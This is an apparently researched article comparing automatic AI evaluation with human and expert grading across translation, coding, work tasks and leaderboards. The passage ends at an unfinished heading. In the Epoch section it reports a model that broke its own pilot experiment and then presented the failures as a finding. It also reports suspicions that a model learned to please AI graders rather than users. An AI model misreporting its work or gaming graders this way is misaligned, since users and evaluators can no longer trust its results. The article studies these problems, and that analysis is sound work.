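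For Bhojpuri, by contrast, the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. Human judges gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 1.7 points out of 100, and chrF++ had already ranked it near the bottom. Tau between the human and chrF++ rankings was about 0.68. Text in the wrong language rarely scores well on a simple count of matching strings. But chrF++ didn't work well for Maasai, where it ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first. Human judges ranked that system sixth and gave no system even 10 points.

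Kanojia, Lo and colleagues found the same weakness while preparing references for WMT26 (*In the Blind*, 2026). Ten of that year's language pairs had no human reference, so they had seven models translate the documents and used metrics to choose the best version. A language identification program then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Of the 198 translations from English into Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly all of them in fluent Russian.

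None of the three metrics exposed the problem. Comparing the candidates with each other only reduced the number of flagged translations to 87, because several models had made the same mistake and their agreement counted in its favour. Penalising each candidate that seemed to be in the wrong language, in proportion to the program's confidence, removed all the flagged translations.

Across all the candidates, the three metrics correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.87, mostly because they could all tell usable translations from broken ones. Kanojia and colleagues also checked the metrics on the WMT25 translations that humans rated highest, where choosing between systems is hardest. There the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and only 0.07 for CometKiwi.

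The chosen translations were also entered in WMT26, where people judged them. Where the method had kept a leading model's translation, the result was on a par with the strongest systems. Elsewhere it fell as much as 17 points behind them. Even after the researchers had fixed the language problem, choosing by metric still led to worse results in 2026.

### How good is the human standard?

Human judgement, which all these comparisons treat as the better measurement, also has problems. At WMT25, judges placed the human translations in the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. From English into Icelandic, the human translation beat the best system by 10 points, but from English into Chinese it ranked between eleventh and thirteenth. The translators were professionals, but their work did not go through the checks that a published book or a sworn translation would. Kocmi and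 colleagues add that the judges may also have had their own preferences in style and vocabulary.

A poor reference can distort any metric that relies on it, and which metric is more robust depends on what is wrong with the reference. In a test described in *REBEAL* (2026), researchers deliberately damaged references and ranked nine translation systems again. Five of the seven kinds of damage hardly changed the rankings. But swapping names and other entities reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, for a tau of 0.56. References in the wrong language barely affected the chrF ranking but shifted the rankings by trained metrics.

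Judges often disagree. When several WMT25 annotators scored the same translations, their scores correlated at only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Two other language pairs had a single annotator, so nobody could measure agreement. The ranking of systems can still be useful, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) had ten annotators score the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the scores for a given translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the WMT25 judges varied as much and their errors were independent, the average of the 378 scores each system received for Japanese would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the difference between two systems' averages would have a standard error of about 1.1. Shy-hunyuan-MT was 5.9 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more than this kind of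 noise can plausibly explain.

Averaging doesn't remove preferences that the judges share, or the effects of the scoring method. At WMT25 the literary texts got the highest scores, which surprised the organisers. One of their explanations is that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a correct translation that loses the author's voice. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared human scoring methods and found that they produced inconsistent rankings of the same systems. On a sample from WMT24, the standard WMT method separated eight systems into only two groups, with seven systems in one of them. The small sample is partly responsible, but the full data added only one more group, for the human translation.

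Proietti and colleagues found in 2025 that some metrics agree with human ratings about as well as human annotators do. The Hunyuan team reports a similar result for TransRubric, its grading method, which uses language models to list and weigh the errors in a translation. The team compared pairs of translations of the same text and checked how often each rater preferred the one that experts had scored higher. The ten annotators did so 54.7% of the time on average and TransRubric 59.9%, which placed it fourth among the eleven raters. The experts had started from the annotators' scores, so the comparison may have favoured the annotators.

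The team also calls TransRubric more stable because its scores varied by only about 3 points between runs, but this compares ten runs of the same models with ten different people. The small variation shows reliability, in Campbell and Fiske's sense, but is little evidence of validity. Equal agreement on ordinary translations also does not mean that a metric can replace people when a developer has optimised for it. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL were among the better metrics of their time, but people disagreed with them about the translations selected using MetricX.

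### WMT26 and language models as judges

The WMT26 organisers changed the rules in ways that address several of these problems. They planned to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). The judges would use contrastive evaluation, comparing translations instead of scoring each one separately. Where there were references, most were machine translations that people had corrected or programs had selected (WMT, 2026).

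*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic metric's ranking of the WMT26 systems. Corrected machine translations came first, while translations that people wrote from scratch came in the middle. The corrected translations may be better, or the metric may favour text that resembles machine output, and its scores alone can't show which. Among the machine systems, Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT-5.5 were consistently near the top.

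WMT26 also tested the metrics themselves against the human scores. *Hy-MT3* reproduces these results for eight language pairs, with 1 as the best possible value:

| Metric | Type | Agreement on systems | Agreement on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (gemba-poly) | Language model | 0.884 | 0.510 |
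| COMET22 | Trained, with reference | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Trained, with reference | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Quality estimation | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The best language models clearly did better than the older metrics. The Hunyuan team claims this for all the language models tested, but in its own table chrF beat Llama 3.3 in both columns. Results had been more mixed in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at ranking systems, while metrics that use reference translations were better on individual passages.

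More surprisingly, chrF ranked the systems better than three trained metrics did. One possible reason is metric interference. Many developers use trained metrics to train their systems or select outputs, which inflates some systems' scores more than others, but hardly anyone optimises for chrF. Wrong-language output, the new references, or the new formatting and style instructions could also explain the result. The totals don't show how much each explanation contributes. If interference is the main cause, chrF would lose its advantage once developers started optimising for it.

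Using language models as judges brings back the problem of models scoring related models. TransRubric averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. When the Hunyuan team used it to compare current systems on four sets of translation tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning came first, with 94.1 points against 92.1 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With a GEMBA judge based on an OpenAI model, it came fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The change suggests bias towards the judge's own translations, but only weakly, because the top four were within 0.6 points of each other under GEMBA, and without reasoning DeepSeek's model did about equally poorly under both methods.

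Contestants have begun to select translations with the new judges. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) first tested possible judges on the human scores from WMT25. They checked how well each judge ranked eight randomly chosen translations of each text. From English into Chinese, the best quality-estimation metric reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.05, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations two at a time, reached 0.23. From English into Russian, the figures were 0.09 and 0.31. Even Gemini's values are low, but the human scores for Chinese were so inconsistent that no judge could have come close to 1 on them.

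For their WMT26 entry, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each produce eight versions of every translation, each meant to improve on the last. Gemini 3.5 Flash then chose the best one, comparing every pair in both orders to reduce its bias towards whichever translation came first. This process may well have improved the entry. But anyone who now ranks the WMT26 systems with Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best official metric in the table, is using a model closely related to the one that picked this entry's translations.

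## Expert re-grading of frontier models

Most kinds of work have no equivalent of the yearly WMT translation contest, so professionals often don't check the automatic scores. In a few recent studies, they have done so for software, research tasks and freelance projects.

### Code that passed the tests

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's code only has to pass the project's tests, while in a real open-source project it also has to satisfy the maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers reviewed models' solutions much as they would any other contribution.

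METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by GPT-5 and four Claude models, without being told who or what had written each one. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

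Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 failures to check its assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. Those patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had wrongly rejected a good solution on only one task.

Maintainers can be inconsistent too. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the human-written patches on which the benchmark is based. The projects had accepted all of these years earlier, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest score one could reasonably expect:

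$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted patch}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the scores from the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and could easily be off by 7 points. If the true figure were 61%, the gap would still be large, at about 20 points. The gap appeared in all three projects and hardly changed when METR used a more lenient standard, counting every patch the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

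The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The result also depends on GPT-5. When METR kept only the four models that were state of the art at their release, all of them Claude models, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to be shrinking.

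### GPT-5 and code quality

The top three models scored almost the same on the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63 passing patches, GPT-5 had 61 and Claude Opus 4 had 60. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30.

The maintainers' decisions separated the models more clearly. The average gap between the two graders was 24.2 points for all five models and 20.6 points without GPT-5, which implies a gap of about 5 × 24.2 − 4 × 20.6 = 39 points for GPT-5. Its adjusted score would be roughly a quarter, while the four Claude models averaged about a third. GPT-5 had passed the tests more often than three of the Claude models, so it very probably fell below at least one of those three under the maintainers' grading.

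METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models at code quality, which covers problems such as long-winded code and ignoring a project's conventions. Code quality also accounts for much of the progress between Claude models. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Opus 4's patches than of 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the rejected ones now worked but were badly written. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

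None of this requires gaming, since the tests don't measure how well the code is written. More seriously, some patches passed the tests but broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem. Counting those patches as successes inflates scores by any standard, but the cause may be tests that check too little rather than gaming.

METR also does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. To test this, researchers could give the same models each project's style guide and one round of comments, then ask the maintainers to review the resulting patches.

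The maintainers' conditions were not fully realistic either. They worked without the automated checks that normally run on a new patch, and they may have recognised some of the human-written patches. On the other hand, METR asked them not to require new tests with each patch, which made it easier for the models' patches to be accepted.

For someone who wants to use a model's first attempt, the lower score is the relevant one, whatever the cause. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR now considers the slowdown slightly less surprising.

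### Epoch AI's own work as a test

METR kept the models' answers and changed only the grader, while Epoch AI also changed the tasks. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed periodically testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work. Ho tried this with parts of his own job in February 2026, and the AI agents failed every task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version with five categories of task, including graphic design and planning research projects. As in a real job, the models have to find the relevant context and use the right tools. Graders check the result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements met, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

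A model that scores 65% may have met mostly the easy requirements, so it is not necessarily 65% of the way to completing the task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and capped the text they could produce at so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow and still produced a cluttered chart.

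Those two models shared the lead in October 2026, with 65% each. In November, Epoch tested their successors and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

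The result is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the index scores of the earlier pair, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give that of Fable 5.2:

| | Index, earlier → later model | Work tasks, earlier → later model |
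|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | 166 → about 174 | 65% → 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Fable 5.2 | 164 → 174 | 65% → 82% |

Both companies' models gained 8 to 10 points on the index, but only Anthropic's gained on the work tasks. The Texas schools showed a similar pattern, with large gains on the state's test and much smaller ones on the national test.

The comparison of gains is only approximate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical method on 4 November, between the earlier and later scores. The work tasks can change too. Epoch removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, which keeps the test difficult but takes points away from the model that had mastered it. Neither change affects the 17-point gap in November, because Epoch compared the two newer models in the same round.

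### Measurements that favour Astra

Astra is ahead in OpenAI's own figures, which include results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a measure that gives partial credit, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting.

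Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. Suppose Astra averaged 55.5 on its 122 tasks and Fable averaged 50 on its 113. Astra's lead on the shared tasks would be about 2 points if it scored 100 on the nine extra tasks, and about 10 points if it scored 0 on them. Comparing the models on the 113 shared tasks would remove this uncertainty.

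Astra also leads on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.3% for Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. With 206 tasks, a score of 19.3% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, about as large as Astra's lead.

The alignment tasks, which test whether a model behaves as it should, account for most of that lead. Astra scored 37.6% on them and Fable 9.3%. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* notes that every field has equal weight, so this 28.3-point difference accounts for 28.3/11 = 2.6 points of Astra's 2.9-point overall lead. On average, the two models are almost level across the other ten fields.

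Much of Astra's gain in alignment came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. That behaviour is useful if it also occurs outside the test. But safety filters sometimes stop models from attempting tasks in alignment, cybersecurity and biology. Kan and colleagues therefore made a second ranking that excluded these three fields and gave partial credit in law and finance, where nearly every model had scored zero at the benchmark's launch. OpenAI still came first. Kan and colleagues consider either ranking defensible, since a refusal makes a model less useful but is little evidence of how intelligent it is.

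### Why the results differ

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suspects that Astra has learned to be very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Kan and colleagues blame Astra's unpleasant manner on very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor example data. Heavy optimisation also made the true score fall in the reward model experiments, so the two accounts are consistent.

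If Mowshowitz is right, Astra should do worse when people grade its work, as it did at Epoch. But Epoch's tasks also differ from those in the index, so the change of grader may not explain the result. METR's result for GPT-5 better isolates the effect of the grader, because the maintainers reviewed the same patches that had passed the tests.

Another explanation is that the measurements reward different strengths. Hong and colleagues found in October that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. User reports that Mowshowitz collected suggest this contrast is especially strong for Astra. Several people praised its mathematics and code reviews. At Every, whose team of 30 tests new models on its daily work, nobody who tried Astra switched back to it, and the team complained about its writing and lack of variety in design. If Astra is better at hard, well-defined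 problems and Fable at deciding what a vague request calls for, both rankings could be right.

Kan and colleagues think such complaints reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, and that most people who post about models don't give them problems hard enough to show their ability. This is a reasonable objection to impressions on social media, but it is less convincing against Epoch's result, because the graders assessed finished work against a list of requirements.

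Luck could also explain part of the gap, since Epoch's test is small. Suppose the difference between the two models varies across task categories with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average difference over five categories would have a standard error of 20/√5, or about 9 points, so a gap of 17 points would be just under two standard errors.

Grades also depend on the grader's taste. Under30CEO reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on part of GDPval, an earlier OpenAI benchmark of professional work. Epoch's list of requirements probably makes its grading more consistent, but the list reflects what one employer wants, and another organisation might have preferred the cluttered chart.

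Epoch's result is good evidence that Fable was more useful for Epoch's work, but it doesn't show that Astra's benchmark scores are inflated. To find out, Epoch could have an AI grader mark the same work against the same requirements. If the AI grader put Astra only 5 points behind instead of 17, Astra's work would appeal more to AI graders than to people. If the gap stayed at 17, the cause would more likely be the choice of tasks.

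### An AI judge calibrated on older models

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators would like an AI judge that applies the experts' standard. Hong's November results give some reason to doubt that a model would do so, because the models tended to rank their own output above better human work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tested such a judge on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark it developed with Scale Labs.

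The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the index as 240 freelance projects supplied by 358 professionals, in fields that include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each model's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model did at least as well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than eight months, with Claude Fable 5 reaching the higher figure.

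The centre's judge was an AI agent that opened both versions of a project in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The researchers calibrated it on four earlier models, choosing a single threshold so that it accepted about as much of their work as people had, 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
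|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

At least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted were ones that people had rejected. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates.

The judge ranked the models much more accurately than it estimated how much freelance work they can do, which it got wrong by a factor of two or three. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. It placed both new models well above the older ones and correctly put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, though it reduced Opus 4.8's lead from five projects to two.

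Random mistakes can't easily explain the overestimate. Suppose the quality of the work follows a normal distribution and the judge's random errors vary as much as the quality does. If better models raise the human acceptance rate from 3.3% to 6.2%, the judge's rate should rise only to about 5%, because its errors obscure part of the improvement. The newer models' work must have had some feature that raised the judge's ratings more than people's.

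The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because checking a project takes the same skills as doing it. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and current agents often can't operate such software reliably.

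The newer models' use of an AI critic may also have contributed to the overestimate. A second AI agent inspected each model's work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision until the agent approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results, but it also meant that the models were revising their work to pass a review much like the AI judge's. Translation systems that choose their output with one metric tend to score too well on related metrics for the same reason. Running the newer models again without the critic would show how much of the overestimate it caused. If the judge still accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, the critic could not be the main cause.

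## Leaderboards recalculated with other weights and votes

Recalculating a leaderboard from existing grades or votes takes very little time or money, unlike hiring professionals to compare 240 freelance projects. Recalculation often reverses rankings, and the reversals usually have a simpler explanation than gaming.

### When weights can change the order

Many leaderboards rank models by a weighted sum of their benchmark scores. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the scores of models A and B on benchmark $k$, and $w_k$ its weight. Then

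$$\sum_k w_k a_k \geq \sum_k w_k b_k \ \text{ for all non-negative weights} \iff a_k \geq b_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

If model A is ahead of or level with model B on every benchmark, no weights can put A behind, because each term in A's weighted sum is at least as large as the matching term in B's. If B is ahead on even one benchmark, giving that benchmark all the weight puts B ahead of A. A model dominates another if it is at least level on every benchmark and ahead on at least one.

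Here is an invented example with three benchmarks:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Equal weights | Weights of 30%, 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| Model B | 72 | 71 | 66 | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| Model C | 78 | 66 | 59 | 67.7 | 66.8 |

Raising the weight of writing from a third to 40% puts B ahead of A, even though nobody has gamed the benchmark. A is better at mathematics, B is better at writing, and their overall scores are close. C would overtake B if mathematics had enough weight, but no weighting would put it ahead of A, which scores at least as high in every subject.

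When two models are of similar quality, one rarely beats the other on every benchmark. If each had an even chance of winning each of nine benchmarks, one of them would win all nine only 0.4% of the time. Journal du Net's French comparison, *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, lists nine benchmarks. Astra wins five and Fable wins four. On the seven scored from 0 to 100, Astra averages 2.8 points more. Fable's largest lead is 7.8 points, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. Fable would come first if that test's weight rose from one seventh to more than 37% and the other six shared the rest equally.

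### Epoch's index by subject

The leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on which domain is measured. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September 2026 with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led 167 to 164 in software engineering.

Nobody sets the weights in this index by hand. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

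$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c - d)}}$$

where $c$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A single calculation estimates these numbers for all models and benchmarks at once, so a model's index can shift slightly when new results for other models arrive. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Astra's overall lead is therefore a tenth of the distance between those two older models.

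The indices for mathematics and software engineering use subsets of the overall index's benchmarks, and Epoch puts all three on the same scale. Switching from the overall index to the one for software engineering in effect gives every other subject a weight of zero. The result is useful to a programmer, but it doesn't show that Astra's overall lead is inflated. Astra's scores would look much the same whether it was unusually good at mathematics or its developer had fitted it to mathematics benchmarks.

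Epoch acknowledges that the index overestimates models when their developers optimise for particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Recombining the same scores can't settle whether they do, but new tasks can provide fresh evidence. Epoch took such tasks from its own work to test Astra's and Fable's successors.

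### How many weightings give the same ranking

Dominance is all or nothing, so it is also useful to measure how far the weights can move before the order changes. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, define the stability of a ranking as the share of all possible weightings that produce it:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{volume of the weightings that give this ranking}}{\text{volume of all weightings}}$$

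With two components, each weighting can be represented as an angle from 0° (all the weight on the first) to 90° (all on the second). Two items swap order at the angle where their weighted scores are equal. A ranking is stable if the nearest such angles on either side of its weighting are far apart.

One of their examples has five job candidates with scores for aptitude and experience:

| Candidate | Aptitude | Experience | Sum |
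|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 1.35 |

No candidate dominates another, so each of the ten pairs changes order at some angle, and eleven rankings are possible. With equal weights the order is 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Candidates 5 and 1 swap at about 42° and candidates 4 and 3 at about 50°, so this order holds over 8 of the 90 degrees, a stability of 9%. In that range, experience gets between 48% and 55% of the weight.

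An employer who considers aptitude twice as important gets the order 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, which has a stability of 39%. Asudeh and colleagues also let the producer of a ranking limit the calculation to weightings that seem reasonable. If this employer would accept any ratio within 20% of 2, the stability in that range is 100%, because no pair changes order.

Asudeh and colleagues regard low stability as a possible sign that someone chose the weights to get a particular result. But a long ranking is nearly always unstable. CSMetrics, which ranks computer science departments by two citation measures, can produce 336 different rankings of its top 100, so the average stability is 0.3%. With a weight of 0.3, Cornell comes eleventh, and that ranking's stability is exactly average. The most stable ranking, which 2% of the weightings produce, swaps Cornell with Toronto and puts it tenth. Its weight is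 0.608, which reflects a very different view of how much each measure matters. On an AI leaderboard with a hundred models, it makes more sense to calculate the stability of the top place, or of the order of two models, than of the whole ranking.

High stability doesn't rule out gaming either. A model trained on leaked questions from every benchmark in the index may dominate all the others. Its first place would then have a stability of 100%.

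### An index that changed twice in a week

The company Artificial Analysis publishes an index that combines several benchmarks, and it revised the index twice in early September 2026. The Turkish broadcaster's report TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the results for three versions:

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Weight on private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 20% |
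| 4.2 | 57 | 55 | 40% |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 45% |

The report gives the 20% figure for version 4.1 as a whole. Artificial Analysis (2026) put more weight on private tests to prevent gaming. Fable's lead disappeared as that weight rose, so someone might conclude that Fable had been fitted to the public tests.

The details don't support this well. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with private questions, on which Fable leads Astra 1662 to 1562 in Journal du Net's table. The same revision also removed a science test that had become too easy, added a test on long documents and improved the grading system, so nobody can attribute the narrower gap to private questions alone. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced a banking test with a version of AutomationBench and moved to a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Journal du Net shows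 Astra ahead by 10 points on AutomationBench and by 2 points on the new Terminal-Bench. Fable's remaining lead may have disappeared simply because the new tests suit Astra.

In late October the company released version 5, with 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, concludes that the new version removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. That may be partly true, and it fits Epoch's remark about open-weight models. But version 5 also gave much more weight to practical agent tasks, and its largest coding test grades code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it, instead of only by whether it passes tests. Open models might have done worse on such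 work even if every question had always been private.

Artificial Analysis could isolate the effect by calculating the index twice from one version's tests, first with only the public questions and then with only the private ones. The public and private questions would need to be of the same kind and difficulty. If the open models were 3 points behind on the public questions and 12 points behind on the private ones, fitting to the public questions would be the most likely explanation.

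### Separating general ability from noise

Researchers can also estimate what the scores have in common instead of choosing new weights. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues did this in *AI Cartography* (2026) for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for open models. They compared six accounts of how answers to questions from the leaderboard's six benchmarks are related. In one, the benchmarks measure unrelated abilities, and in another, they all measure a single ability.

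The account they adopted combines the two. For model $i$ and question $j$ in benchmark $k$, it is

$$y_{ikj} = \lambda^{(g)}_{kj}\, g_i + \lambda^{(f)}_{kj}\, f_{ik} + \epsilon_{ikj}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $f_{ik}$ is a separate strength on that benchmark, and $\epsilon_{ikj}$ is the remaining error. The $\lambda$ terms measure how much the question depends on each. A more flexible version, in which the separate strengths could be correlated, fitted the data slightly better, with a score of 0.04 instead of 0.05 on a standard measure of misfit. But it was much worse at predicting answers that the researchers had held back, apparently because it had fitted noise in the data. Given one right and one wrong answer, it assigned the higher probability to the right one 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the simpler version.

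The equation resembles the division of a score into quality, fit and noise, but $g$ is not the same as quality. If a developer practises for all six benchmarks, the model's general factor rises, and the gaming looks like general ability. The method can reveal a model whose score depends on one benchmark much more than its other results would suggest.

None of the six accounts fully explained why models tended to get the same questions right. Some questions therefore partly repeat each other, so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent questions would. The models are not independent either, since many are slightly altered copies of a few originals.

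Hardy and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in scores was associated with different features of the models. Information about who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to ranking, more than the model's architecture or type of tuning. This could be because some contributors tuned their models for the leaderboard, or because some trained better models. The researchers warn that this category also reflects differences in documentation and in whether a model is still available, so the 9% is not an estimate of gaming.

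Noise also affects conclusions about progress. To check how consistently larger models score higher, they calculated

$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \text{variance of the slope}}$$

where $\beta$ is the average gain in score from a tenfold increase in size, and the variance is how much that gain differs between benchmarks, contributors and other groups. For ordinary scores $R$ was 0.53, so the differences between groups were almost as large as the average gain itself. For the general factor it was 0.97. A statement such as "models ten times larger score 8 points higher" is therefore unreliable for any particular benchmark, although size predicts what the benchmarks have in common very well.

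### How many benchmarks a developer would have to rig

Some ways of combining scores are easier to exploit than others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats a leaderboard as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates. Training a model on one of the datasets is then like bribing a voter to rank that candidate higher. For each model, the researchers calculated how many datasets its developer would have to train on for it to reach first place, then took the median across all models.

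They compared several rules for ranking models. An arithmetic mean averages a model's scores across datasets. A mean win rate averages the share of rivals that a model beats on each dataset, regardless of the margin. Pairwise majority compares models two at a time, and the winner is the one that scores higher on more datasets.

| | MMLU on Helm | BIG-Bench Hard on the Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
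| Models | 22 | 4,507 |
| Datasets | 57 | 24 |
| Needed under mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |
| Needed under arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the median score and pairwise majority each required 12 datasets.

A made-up case shows why the win rate is harder to game this way. Suppose that a model scores 50 on each of ten datasets and the leader averages 62. If training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100, each rigged dataset adds 5 points to its mean, and rigging three puts it ahead. Now suppose that the model beats 30% of its rivals on each dataset and the leader beats 90%. Each rigged dataset adds only 7 points to the model's average win rate, because the win rate on a dataset can't exceed 100%, so the developer has to rig nine.

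The researchers also prove that finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to rig is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. This gives little protection in practice, because exact methods can handle twenty-four datasets, and a developer who only wants to reach the top doesn't need the set that takes the least effort.

The numbers probably make leaderboards look harder to game than they are. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on one dataset has no effect on the others, but training on one reasoning task may well improve results on another. The median is also for a middling model, while the developers with the strongest motive to cheat may already be near the top and need to train on far fewer datasets.

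Adding slightly worse copies of a model to a leaderboard can raise its mean win rate relative to other models. If model B beats its copies on every dataset and model A beats them on only some, B gains on A without improving. On a leaderboard full of altered copies, this can happen without anyone planning it. Mean win rate also counts a win by 0.1 points as much as a win by 30, which discards information that users may want, so it may not measure quality well even where it is hard to rig.

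### Three votes out of 57,477

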